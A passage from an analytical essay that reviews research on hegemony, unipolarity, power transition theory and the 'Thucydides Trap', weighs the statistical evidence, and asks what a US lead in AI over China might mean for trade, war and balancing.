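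Statistical studies face this problem from the start. The political scientist Edward Mansfield's *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade* (1992) related the level of world trade to hegemony and to an index of how unequally the major powers shared economic and military strength, using data at roughly five-year intervals from about 1850 to 1965. Mansfield controlled for wars and world income, and measured trade one, three and five years later. He ran the analysis with both Gilpin's dates, which count Britain as hegemonic until 1914, and those of the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, which end British hegemony in 1873.

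The results depended on the dates chosen for hegemony, and all the factors in the model were statistically significant only in the version that used Gilpin's dates and a three-year delay. Mansfield also found that trade was higher when power was either very concentrated or quite evenly spread, and lowest in between. This partly supports the theory, but the high trade when power was evenly spread contradicts the claim that openness needs a hegemon. The sample was also very small, with only four observations from after the Second World War, so the result depends heavily on the century of British dominance.

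A newer study with far more data, *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025), uses some 77,000 international treaties signed between 1800 and 2020 to measure how far countries had aligned their policies. It finds that powerful states sign disproportionately many treaties, that countries with more treaties between them trade more, and that the treaties tend to come before the trade. Two countries that have each signed many treaties with the same hegemon also trade more with each other than the treaties between them would suggest. This is the best evidence so far that a large state can draw others into a common system without force.

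The link between hegemony and treaty-making does not prove that hegemons cause trade. Governments may sign treaties because they expect trade to grow anyway. Broner and colleagues' index of power also includes diplomatic indicators, so some link with treaty-making is built in. The latest fall in treaty-making is proportionally comparable to those of the two world wars, and they date it to the early 2000s, when the United States was still far ahead of every other country. A simple version of the theory would predict a later fall.

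In their model, a leader can threaten not to trade with countries that do not adopt its policies, which wins it a loyal bloc but loses it business elsewhere. A very large leader does not need the threat, and a small one would attract too few followers, so threats are most useful to a medium-sized leader. Eichengreen's model of exchange rates, though built quite differently, also implies that a leader turns from payments to punishment as its advantage shrinks.

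### American policy in 2025 and 2026

Before his first term, Donald Trump complained that in NATO "you feel like the jerk" when others do not pay. Stokes thought Trump had misjudged the costs and benefits, and predicted that American elites would try to "snap back" to the old policy once he left office. They did so only in part. President Biden repaired relations with allies but kept most of the tariffs on China and did not rejoin the Pacific trade agreement that Trump had abandoned.

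In his second term Trump went much further. In April 2025 he announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every country, including allies. Over the year the average US tariff rose from about 2.5 percent to more than 10 percent, the highest since the 1940s. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of these tariffs did not authorize them. The same day, Trump announced a temporary global tariff under another law.

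Stokes had found that Trump's early security policy was closer to tradition than his speeches were, but that became harder to say from 2025. In March of that year the United States briefly suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. In June, under heavy American pressure, NATO members agreed to raise defense and related spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035. In December Trump's administration wrote in its National Security Strategy that the days of "propping up the entire world order like Atlas" were over. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his plan to acquire Greenland, a territory of Denmark, a NATO ally, and then withdrew the threat. The same month he ordered the United States to leave dozens of international organizations.

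The United States still had the largest economy at market exchange rates, the main reserve currency and the most powerful armed forces, but its government wanted to use them differently. A country can elect a government that refuses to lead even when the country benefits from leading. Stokes attributes the erosion of support for leadership to rising inequality, since American business as a whole did well out of the open economy while many American workers did not.

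Under Trump, the United States supplied less and, as a coercive leader would, demanded more in return for what it still supplied. In October 2025 the Treasury arranged a $20 billion credit line for Argentina, whose president was a political ally, and Trump suggested that American generosity would depend on how that president's party did in the coming election. Kindleberger wanted a leader to provide this kind of emergency lending, but Trump offered it only to an ally.

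So far the rest of the world has not repeated the protectionism of the 1930s. China and Canada retaliated against American tariffs, but most governments did not, and many accepted unfavorable deals. World trade grew in 2025. In January 2026 the European Union signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded another with India. This is roughly what Keohane would have expected, but it is too early to say he was right. Tariffs take years to redirect trade, and no worldwide banking panic has tested whether Washington would again lend dollars to everyone who needed them.

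### Open trade is not the same as peace

The record on economic order supports a limited version of the theory. A dominant state can make an open economy easier to build, especially after a disaster, and it is hard to replace as a lender in a financial panic. But its size does not ensure that it will do either, and other states can keep much of the system going without its help.

The record gives much less support to the idea that the leading economic power also keeps the peace. Between 1900 and 1913, trade was becoming more open and the gold standard was working well for the countries at its center, yet those countries soon went to war with one another. The American economic order after 1945 left out the Soviet Union, so it is weak evidence of how a leader and its main rival get along. The United States also took up economic leadership only after a world war had ruined its competitors, so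 some of the order that followed may have resulted from the war rather than from American leadership.

*The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield 1992) found that wars were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and less frequent when it was more equal or more concentrated. If that pattern holds, a very large lead might coincide with fewer wars, but a move from rough equality to a modest lead could coincide with more.

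## War and resistance when one state is far ahead

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States gained a larger military lead than any state in modern history had held. Most scholars of international relations expected this lead to be short and to provoke resistance. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that it would last and would keep the peace, as long as the United States stayed involved abroad. His argument is closer than Kindleberger's to what advocates of an AI lead have in mind, because it is about war.

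### Why rivals might give up

Great powers have often fought over which of them would lead, and have often started wars they wrongly expected to win. Wohlforth thought a big enough lead removed both dangers. Suppose one state has 50 units of military strength and its rival has 45. Each can persuade itself that better generals or one more ally would bring victory, and at least one of them is wrong. If the rival has only 10, both governments know how a war would end, so the weaker one gives way without fighting and doesn't start an arms race it cannot win. The leader can also calm quarrels between other states, because everyone knows the side it joins will win.

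According to Brooks and Wohlforth's *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), the United States was about to spend more on defense in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, using about 3.5 percent of its national income. It spent three times as much on military research as the next six powers together, and its economy was twice the size of Japan's, then the second largest. Earlier leading states had been strong in some areas and weak in others. Britain at its height had the best navy and the most trade, but France and Russia both had more soldiers and higher military spending.

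The breadth of the American lead mattered to the argument. In the chapter *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (2002), Wohlforth explained that when a leader is strong in only one kind of power, its rivals try to make the other kinds count for more, but that this is much harder against a state that is ahead in all of them.

### The balance that did not form

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential balance-of-power theorist of the period, expected the American lead to end. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he called unipolarity the least durable distribution of power. He argued that a dominant state weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad. Even if it behaves well, other states cannot be sure it will continue to, so some of them arm or look for allies, as European states did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Waltz thought China, Japan, Russia or a European coalition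 might restore the balance, and that Japan was closer to great-power status than China. Christopher Layne had predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that the world would return to having several great powers sometime between 2000 and 2010.

Waltz thought theorists could predict that a balance of power would return but not when, because the timing depended on how particular governments responded to the pressure. This makes his prediction almost impossible to refute and of little use for judging whether other states will resist during a two-year AI lead.

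In the 1990s hardly any major power balanced against the United States. According to Wohlforth's chapter, combined military spending by Britain, France, Germany and Japan fell from $160 billion in 1995 to $147 billion in 2000, at constant prices. Russia and China announced a "strategic partnership", but it consisted largely of Russian arms sales, and President Putin quickly sought closer ties with Washington after the September 2001 terrorist attacks.

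Wohlforth explained this partly by free riding. Suppose the leader has 50 units of strength and five other states have 10 each. All five would have to ally to match the leader, and any one of them could prevent this by staying out. Five coalitions against Napoleon failed because members gave up or changed sides, and the sixth succeeded only after his defeats in Russia and Spain had shown that France was weaker than it looked.

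Geography also made balancing harder. The other powers of the 1990s were neighbors, while the United States was across an ocean. If Japan had armed itself to match American strength, it would have frightened China long before it worried the United States. Several of these states were also American allies, and balancing would have meant overturning an arrangement that benefited them.

Stephen Walt amended balance-of-power theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats, and that the threat a state poses depends on its power, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States after 1945, although the Soviet Union was the weaker superpower. Paul argued similarly in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005) that China, France, Germany, India and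 Russia refrained from balancing militarily against the United States after the Cold War because they did not fear that it would take away their sovereignty.

These explanations lead to different advice. Washington could do as it liked if American power was simply too great to oppose, but if other states held back because they felt safe, it had to keep them feeling safe. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a partial test. China, France and Russia opposed it at the United Nations but did not form a military alliance in response. That fits Wohlforth's explanation, though it also fits Walt's, since the French and Chinese governments had no reason to think they would be invaded next.

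In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne objected that Wohlforth's side had mistaken the absence of new great powers for proof that no state was trying to become one. Layne pointed to what he called "leash-slipping", in which a state builds up its forces so that it can act without the leader, even though it does not expect the leader to attack. The European Union's plan for a rapid reaction force of 60,000 would count as a modest example, although the force would still have depended on NATO's command systems.

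Chinese economic growth was the main reason the easy American dominance of the 1990s ended. China already stood out in the spending figures for 1995 to 2000, with an increase from $14 billion to $23 billion. Brooks and Wohlforth cited a Chinese intelligence estimate that by 2020 China would have between slightly more than a third and slightly more than half of American capabilities. In 2020 its economy alone was about 70 percent as large as the American one at market exchange rates. In 1999 Wohlforth thought no state was likely to rival the United States in any of the underlying elements of power "for many decades", but China overtook it in manufacturing output around 2010. China grew inside the open trading system the United States had built, much as Krasner's argument about open trade and future competitors would suggest.

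Russia and China drew closer after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Russia signed a mutual defense treaty with North Korea in 2024. Defense Priorities (2024), which favors a more restrained American foreign policy, blames America's pursuit of dominance for uniting these adversaries. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was still unipolar. Critics replied in the exchange *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) that China needed only sufficient quantities of "good enough" technology, and that a better-equipped United States might not win a war against it. One reply, republished by the Cato Institute, noted that American policymakers doubted they could meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time.

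### Wars with states that have no protector

In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro asked whether the American lead was peaceful, while others argued about how long it would last. He agreed with Wohlforth that great powers cannot go to war with each other when only one exists. He divided the other states into major powers, chiefly the nuclear-armed states, which could deter an American attack, and minor powers, which could not.

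During the Cold War, a minor power that quarreled with Washington could turn to Moscow. This made the quarrel more dangerous for the world but often protected the minor power, as Soviet backing helped protect Cuba. Under unipolarity, a minor power has no other great power to turn to. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained that "we don't have a patron anymore".

Most minor powers go along with the leader. In Monteiro's account, those that resist usually do so because the leader protects a neighbor they are in conflict with, or because they dislike the existing situation enough to take large risks. Without a strong ally, they have to arm themselves, and the surest protection is a nuclear weapon. The leader demands that they stop, because it could hardly ever coerce or overthrow a nuclear-armed government. A government that refuses may be attacked before its weapons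 are ready, but agreeing would leave it defenseless. Each such war gives other resisters a reason to build their weapons faster. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons.

Monteiro thought the kinds of war that occur depend on which of three strategies the leader follows. Under *defensive dominance*, the leader tries to keep borders, alliances and the distribution of power as they are, and small states get into wars by misjudging what it will tolerate. He put most American policy from the end of the Cold War to September 2001 in this category. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 because he believed the United States would let him. Serbian leaders made a similar mistake over Kosovo in 1999 and counted on Russia's support, but Russia eventually pressed them to accept NATO's terms.

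These cases weaken Wohlforth's claim that a large lead prevents miscalculation. Saddam Hussein knew that the United States was stronger than Iraq, but he was wrong about whether it would fight. A larger lead makes it easier to tell which state is stronger but does little to show whether that state will fight.

Under *offensive dominance*, the leader tries to change the existing situation in its favor, for example by replacing a hostile government. Monteiro's main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iraq's leaders hoped that France or Russia would prevent the war and that, if they failed, heavy casualties would turn the American public against it. Neither happened before the government fell, three weeks after the invasion began.

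The third strategy is *disengagement*, in which the leader gives up its alliances and brings its forces home. It then fights fewer wars, but regional powers lose the outside force that kept them from fighting one another. Monteiro argued that a partial withdrawal would combine the problems of staying and leaving, since hostile small states would still fear an attack and keep arming. The United States has never disengaged worldwide, so he had no case to test this on. He noted that it largely left Africa alone after withdrawing from Somalia in 1994. Four years later, a war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo drew in the armies of at least seven African states. The war fits his expectation, although it had many local causes and the United States might not have stopped it anyway.

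### Counting the wars

Monteiro compared the period after the Cold War with two earlier ones by counting "great-power years", one for each great power in each year. He counted only wars between states.

| Period | Great-power years | Years at war | Share at war | New wars per great-power year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 791 | 143 | 18% | 4.2% |
| 1946–1989, two great powers | 88 | 14 | 16% | 3.4% |
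| 1990–2011, one great power | 22 | 13 | 59% | 18.2% |

The United States was thus at war in 13 of the 22 years, but 11 of those years belong to one unbroken stretch that began with the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. From 1990 to 2000 it was at war in 2 years out of 11, or 18 percent, the same share as for the great powers before 1945. The Cold War figure is also low for reasons largely unrelated to the number of great powers. It averages the United States with the Soviet Union, and its count of 14 years at war is too low to cover Korea, Vietnam and the long Soviet war in Afghanistan. For the United States alone, Korea and Vietnam come to about 13 years out of 44, or 30 percent. The American share still roughly doubled after 1989, but that is a much smaller increase than from 16 to 59 percent.

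In *Article Review 17*, a reply to Monteiro, Wohlforth (2012) conceded that his own theory covered only peace among the major powers, and that this peace depended on the United States choosing to stay involved. But he insisted that unipolarity was the most peaceful system on record. He argued that the world was safer than at any time since the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed, or a person's chance of dying in organized violence. He called Monteiro's statistics a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan", because more than 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in those two countries, which a theory about wars between states does not explain.

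Wohlforth also thought that unipolarity had allowed these wars without making them necessary. After Korea and Vietnam, Washington had learned to avoid sending its own troops, and might learn to do so again. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, similarly argued that Monteiro had neglected domestic politics.

Monteiro measured how often the leading state fights, while Wohlforth measured how violent the world is, so both could be right. American soldiers went to war more often, while the average person became less likely to die in a war. Showing that American dominance caused the decline in violence is harder. The nuclear-armed United States and Soviet Union had already avoided fighting each other for four decades before unipolarity began. Deaths in conflict later rose sharply with the Syrian civil war in the 2010s and the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine in the early 2020s. Wohlforth's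 supporters can attribute this rise to a shrinking American lead, but the Syrian war began in 2011, when that lead was still very large.

All of this evidence comes from one dominant state over roughly two decades, a period Monteiro considered too short to test theories of this type. Robert Jervis similarly wrote that scholars had neither a powerful theory of unipolarity nor much evidence about it, in *Unipolarity*, his chapter of *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity* (2011), edited by Ikenberry, Michael Mastanduno and Wohlforth. The one dominant state they could study was a democracy, protected by two oceans, in a world with nuclear weapons. Nobody can say how a different dominant state would have behaved, or how others would have reacted to it.

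### If AI widened the lead again

If AI restored the margin over other countries that the United States had in 2000, Wohlforth's reasoning implies that China would see competition as hopeless, war between great powers would become less likely, and the United States could calm disputes in Asia. But China would have no reason to see competition as hopeless if it expected to catch up in two years. The United States also gained its lead in 1991 because the Soviet Union collapsed. With AI, it would be pulling ahead of a rival that was still intact, and Chinese leaders might see a new bid for dominance even if Americans saw a return to normal.

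Waltz and Layne would expect China to build up its own strength and look for allies, and Layne might expect American allies to develop their own AI so that they could act without Washington. These efforts could take longer than the lead lasted. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argued that the United States could keep its military dominance for a long time if it stayed engaged abroad and accommodated China's economic growth. If China can grow rich despite American dominance, it has less reason to pay for an arms race. Chip controls could undermine this bargain if Beijing concludes that they are meant to hold back its whole economy.

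For Walt, other states' reaction would depend on how threatening the American lead looked. Distance made American power less threatening in the 1990s, but it offers little protection against AI that can break into computer networks on another continent. Other governments would be less alarmed if the United States used such systems only to defend itself and its allies than if it used them to extract concessions, but they might find it hard to tell which it was doing.

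Monteiro's theory applies most directly to small adversaries. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Russia and China condemned the attack without coming to Iran's defense. If the American lead were much larger, a government in Iran's position would have even less hope of finding a protector. It might no longer be able to hide a weapons program from AI systems that searched satellite images and intercepted messages. It could not safely use small moves to test what Washington would accept. If machines did more of the fighting, it also could not count on American casualties to end a war.

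Such a government could still give in, but Libya's example is discouraging. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. The government could also race to build a nuclear weapon before the gap widened further, but that is the course most likely to provoke an attack. North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons, would have more room to refuse.

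The United States would have more choices and fewer reasons to hold back. Monteiro expected opposition at home to form as deaths and spending in wars against small states mounted, eventually pushing the leading state toward disengagement. If AI let the United States fight those wars with few American deaths and little spending, that opposition might never form.

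## Why rising challengers are supposed to bring war, and what the data show

Wohlforth and Monteiro disagreed about a world in which no state could match the leader, whereas power transition theory is about what happens when one can. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics* and tested it with his former student Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980).

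Most scholars in the 1950s thought that a balance of power kept the peace. If two rivals were about equally strong, neither could count on winning, and war became likely when one pulled ahead. Organski argued the reverse, that a large gap in power keeps the peace. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to fight, because it already benefits from the existing rules, and a much weaker state has no hope of changing them by force. War becomes a danger when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. He expected the challenger to start the war, probably while it was still weaker.

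### Growth and grievance

Organski pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it, and many middle and small powers below them. A small power that resents the existing order cannot overturn it, but a great power might. Organski expected the resentful great powers to be latecomers, which had "no share in the creation of the international order". By the time they became strong, the leader and its friends had already divided up the benefits and would part with only a few of them.

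His followers define a state's power as its population multiplied by output per person and by political capacity, which is the government's ability to use the country's resources. Suppose the leader has 100 million people who each produce $50,000 a year, and a political capacity of 1. Its power is 5 trillion. A challenger with 300 million people, output of $15,000 each and a capacity of 0.8 has 3.6 trillion, or 72 percent of the leader's power. If its output per person rises to $18,000, it reaches 86 percent, which is past the 80 percent mark that these researchers use for parity. It could also pass that mark without any growth by raising its political capacity to 1.

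Balance-of-power theorists treat a state's own resources as more or less fixed, so it gains strength mainly by finding allies. Organski and Kugler argue that strength comes from economic and political development at home, which outsiders can do little to stop. A populous country that industrializes late will probably close much of the gap eventually. Even defeat in war may only delay its catching up, since Organski and Kugler found that the losers of major wars made up their losses in less than two decades.

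Besides parity, the theory requires a challenger that is dissatisfied with the existing rules. A satisfied state can catch up with the leader peacefully, while a dissatisfied state that is far weaker has to accept the rules. When a challenger was both dissatisfied and near parity, Organski thought the risk of war was even higher if it had risen quickly, if the leader was inflexible, and if the two countries had no tradition of friendship.

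Organski and his followers have never settled whether war should be expected before or after the challenger overtakes the leader. The political scientist Jack Levy traces their changing answers in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?*. In 1958 Organski argued that the challenger attacks before it overtakes the leader. In 1980 he and Kugler concluded that it attacks afterwards. A restatement of the theory in 2000 reported newer research in which the risk of war rose before the challenger overtook the leader and fell afterwards. Levy objects to the 1958 version because a growing challenger that attacks early will probably lose and would do better to wait. That gives the leader a motive to attack first, which Organski mentioned only briefly and theorists of preventive war later made central to their work.

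The timing matters a great deal to a government deciding how to use a shrinking lead. If the danger of war peaks before the challenger catches up, holding a narrow lead for as long as possible would prolong the most dangerous period, but if it peaks afterwards, a narrow lead is still worth having.

### Twenty cases and five wars

Organski and Kugler tested only the largest wars between great powers for which they had data: the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars. They divided the years since 1860 into periods of about two decades and paired the "contenders", the few states strong enough to compete for first place. They measured power by national output and used the same 80 percent mark for equality.

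| Balance between the two contenders | Cases without war | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, and neither overtook the other | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, and one overtook the other | 5 | 5 |

All five cases of war are in the bottom row. If they were scattered at random among the 20 cases, the chance of all five landing there would be about 1 in 60. But the cases are not independent, because a single world war can involve several pairs of states. If the five cases come from only two separate events, the chance rises to about 1 in 4.

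The table is evidence that overtaking is dangerous, but not that equality alone is, which is a narrower claim than people usually take from it. None of the six cases of equality without overtaking led to war, and half of the overtakings passed without a major war.

The top row of the table matters most for the argument that an American lead would keep the peace, but it contains only four cases. A quarter of all cases in the table ended in war. If the unequal pairs in the top row had the same risk, there would still be about a 32 percent chance that all four avoided war. The record is consistent with the idea that a large lead is safe, but four cases are too few to establish it.

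Levy and Chan also question the choice of wars. Prussia fought France for position in Europe, and Japan fought Russia over Korea and Manchuria. The theory is about attempts to take over Britain's place or rewrite its rules, and none of these four countries was trying to do either. Levy thinks even the world wars fit the theory poorly, because Germany wanted above all to dominate the European continent, and in 1914 it worried more about Russia than about Britain.

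### What happens when researchers change the measure

Organski and Kugler found their pattern only among contenders. In 1988 Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama reported that power transitions predicted war among all the major powers, but they had also changed the method, the measure of power and the list of states. De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997), in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, therefore repeated the analysis with two common measures, gross domestic product and the composite index of the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic database on war. They found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended heavily on the measure and the states included.

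The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same rivalry. The composite index averages each state's share of total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, soldiers and military spending. On this index the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s, but its GDP never reached half of the American level. The Cold War therefore counts against the theory if power is measured by the index, because a dissatisfied challenger overtook the leader without a major war. If power is measured by GDP, the Cold War supports the theory, because it was a long peace under a clear leader.

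Another flaw is that the index can register a transition when nothing has changed in either country. In a simplified version that averages only each country's shares of total steel and soldiers, suppose country A makes 60 units of steel and has 20 soldiers, while country B makes 30 and has 40. Each holds two-thirds of one total and one-third of the other, so they score the same. If a third country with 100 soldiers and no steel is added, A's advantage in steel counts for as much as before, but B's advantage in soldiers becomes a small part of a much larger total. B's score drops from 100 percent of A's to 74 percent, and the pair is no longer at parity.

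Forecasts about China have the same weakness. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) built another index, on which China passes the United States before 2060 in 26 of 29 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s.

Woosang Kim changed the measure by adding the support each state could expect from allies to its own strength. His studies of great-power wars between 1816 and 1975 found that wars tended to come when the two sides were roughly equal by this measure. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), which he wrote with James Morrow, models a rising state's choice between fighting now and waiting until it is stronger. The state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, if it dislikes the status quo, and if it expects light losses. AI that took over much of the fighting could lead a state to expect light losses.

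Kim and Morrow also found a gap in Organski's reasoning. If everyone can see a state rising, it should ask for a little more each year and get it, so grievances never build up. Parity also has no special importance in such bargaining, since going from 60 to 70 percent of the leader's power should strengthen a state's demands just as going from 95 to 105 percent does. If both governments expected a transition to end in a world war, that expectation should deter them.

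Kim and Morrow concluded that power transitions cause small wars, some of which grow. The Thirty Years' War began as a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War as an Austrian attack on Serbia, and the Second as a German attack on Poland. Each spread because other powers had interests at stake and joined in. If they are right, the severity of a war between the two strongest states depends little on the size of the gap between them and more on how many other countries' disputes would pull in their allies.

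Great-power transitions are so rare that better statistics are of limited help, so Douglas Lemke looked for more cases in regional hierarchies, which he treated as smaller versions of the global one. In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), he grouped the states of South America, the Middle East, East Asia and Africa by which neighbors could reach each other with an army, given the distance and terrain. He measured dissatisfaction by unusually fast military build-ups. Local rivals were more likely to fight when they were at parity or dissatisfied, much as the theory predicts, although wars were rarer in the poorest regions than he expected. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (1999), DiCicco and Levy considered an early version of this model real progress, but thought that work on who starts transition wars, when and why was deteriorating.

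Lemke's results are probably the best reason to take the theory seriously, because he did not choose cases because they were famous. They are weaker evidence about the United States and China, since two South American neighbors could fight over a border without deciding who wrote the rules of world trade, and neither had nuclear weapons.

### How to tell whether a state is dissatisfied

Dissatisfaction is harder to measure than GDP because no statistical office publishes figures on it. According to E-International Relations, an online journal, Organski at first suggested two signs of a dissatisfied state: it had no alliance with the dominant state, and it had taken no part in creating the existing order. Later researchers wanted a measure they could calculate for hundreds of pairs of states. Greve and Levy (2017) review the main attempts in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and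 War* and find a fault in each.

- **Similar alliances.** If two states have many of the same allies, researchers assume that they want similar things. But states with strong common interests may not bother with a treaty, so a lack of shared allies need not mean hostility.
- **Military build-ups.** A state may arm because it wants to overturn the order, or because its neighbor is arming.
- **The cost of borrowing.** A government that pays high interest rates may resent a system that leaves it short of capital. But lenders also charge more when they expect a war.

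Measuring dissatisfaction by military buildup or interest rates risks circular reasoning. Suppose a satisfied state learns in 1910 that its neighbor is planning an attack. It doubles its army, its lenders demand higher interest, and war begins in 1914. A researcher using either measure will record a dissatisfied state that went to war, as the theory predicts, even though the state armed and its interest rate rose only because war was approaching. Organski and Kugler wrote that "satisfied powers do not fight", but Britain in 1914 and the United States in 1917 went to war even though they were fairly content with the world as it was.

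Greve and Levy address this problem by reading what leaders said and wrote before deciding on war, using the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 as a test case. Japanese leaders resented China's control over Korea and Japan's low rank in an East Asian order centered on China, and they wanted the Western powers to treat Japan as an equal. Several crises over Korea had passed without war. Greve and Levy find that Japan chose war only once it reached parity with China, as the theory predicts.

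The study is careful, but it also shows how flexible the theory is. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1890 was still about five times the size of Japan's. In the formula for power, Japan would have needed about four times China's political capacity to reach 80 percent of China's power. That ratio may fairly describe a modernizing state facing a failing dynasty, but it would have been hard to estimate in 1893, before Japan had won. Greve and Levy also found that Japan's growing strength changed what its leaders thought they deserved. If power can create dissatisfaction, the two conditions are not independent, and a state that is satisfied at 60 percent of the leader's strength may not be satisfied at 90 percent.

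The evidence conflicts on whether China is dissatisfied today. The People's Republic is not an American ally and did not help write the rules of the 1940s, so by Organski's first test it is dissatisfied. But it also grew rich under those rules, and He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, describe it as defending many international institutions while trying, with partial success, to set up new ones. Chan argues that the United States has been more determined than China to change the status quo. Power transition theorists assume that the dominant state is satisfied because it made the rules. An American government that leaves dozens of international organizations and threatens its allies with tariffs doesn't fit that assumption.

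### Allison's sixteen cases

This theory is best known as the "Thucydides Trap". Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, took the name from the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on "the rise of Athens and the fear that this instilled in Sparta". The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Allison thinks the United States and China can avoid war, but only with unusual effort.

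The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Britain and France facing a reunited Germany since the 1990s. Columbus's voyages suddenly made Spain a rival to Portugal for overseas empire. The two countries had fought a five-year war to a stalemate in the 1470s, and neither could easily afford another. Both also feared excommunication if they defied the pope, who had proposed a line dividing the new lands between them. They moved the line west by treaty in 1494 and kept to it. No modern institution has comparable power over the United States and China.

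The count of 12 wars in 16 cases is much less informative than it looks. Even if the cases were a random sample, they would be consistent with a true rate of war anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. They are not a random sample, and it is hard to tell what qualifies a case for inclusion. The Hapsburgs count as the rising power against France, then as the ruling power against the Ottoman Empire and Sweden. England fought the Dutch Republic three times between 1652 and 1674, but by the Belfer Center's own account Dutch dominance survived those wars. The list also mixes contests for control of a region with contests for leadership of the world.

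The length of the cases also inflates the count. The Ottoman entry covers wars from 1526 to 1699. If two neighboring great powers have a 2 percent chance of going to war each year, they have an 87 percent chance of at least one war in a century, whether or not either is rising. To show that rising powers make war more likely, Allison would have to compare his cases with similar pairs in which neither state was catching up, and the case file includes no such pairs.

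Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, sorts the faults in Allison's argument into unclear definitions, omitted causes, and biased case selection. Allison did anticipate the complaint that he has too few cases for statistics, in his book's appendix "Seven Straw Men". The Belfer Center's notes on method describe its researchers as still "assembling yardsticks of national power", so they counted the transitions before settling how to measure one.

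Graduate students and faculty at New York University tried to replicate Allison's project and found 21 cases instead of 16. They set aside three as mainly dynastic or religious, reasoning that such quarrels have little to do with the United States and China. Other researchers could reasonably draw up a third list. Allison's cases are useful as stories about how fear and ambition can lead to war, but the 75 percent figure is not a sound basis for estimating the risk.

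### Did the transitions cause the wars?

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, examined the history of the great powers and found little support for any of the theory's main predictions. In their account, hardly any state has ever been dominant enough to shape the international system to its liking over the other major powers' objections. Power transitions are rare and mostly peaceful, and they seldom result from one economy outgrowing another. When a rising and a dominant state did fight, neither was mainly trying to defend or rewrite the international order.

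Their most damaging finding is that transitions more often result from wars than cause them. France replaced Spain as the leading power in continental Europe during the Thirty Years' War, which exhausted Spain. The Soviet Union became a superpower by defeating Germany. Researchers who check whether an overtaking and a war fell in the same 20 years will count such cases as support for the theory, unless they measure power only before the fighting starts.

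This criticism does not refute the theory. Lebow and Valentino set a high bar for dominance, and a supporter could reply that the theory needs only a leading state, not one that controls the others. Power transitions can also be dangerous even if they are rare. In the 2020 roundtable, Patrick Rhamey argues that the theory is probabilistic and that studies have consistently linked parity to a higher chance of war. But if one great power has seldom overtaken another through growth alone, there is very little historical evidence about what would happen if AI enabled one to do so.

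A 2016 essay in Washington Monthly draws on Lebow's research to argue that Sweden, Prussia, Russia, Japan and the United States, as they rose, wanted to join the club of great powers rather than destroy it. The essay adds that established powers have "invariably" tried to let such states in, which is too strong. After Japan defeated China in 1895, Russia, Germany and France made Japan return the Liaodong Peninsula, and three years later Russia leased the best port there. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904.

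Almost all of this evidence is European. For *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), Xinru Ma and David Kang searched the leading journals and found that articles on the theory dealt almost entirely with European cases after the 1820s, most often the rivalry between Britain and Germany. None used an East Asian case from before the late nineteenth century. Ma and Kang then examined about 1,500 years of East Asian history. Almost every change of dynasty or regime before the twentieth century began with an internal challenge, such as a rebellion or a coup, and the exceptions did not fit the theory either.

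Two of the best-known cases show why. In 1592 the Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea as a step toward conquering Ming China, although Japan was nowhere near parity with China. The invasion failed after six years. In 1644 Chinese rebels took Beijing and brought down the Ming dynasty. The Manchus, who were far fewer than the people they went on to rule, then took over an empire that was already collapsing.

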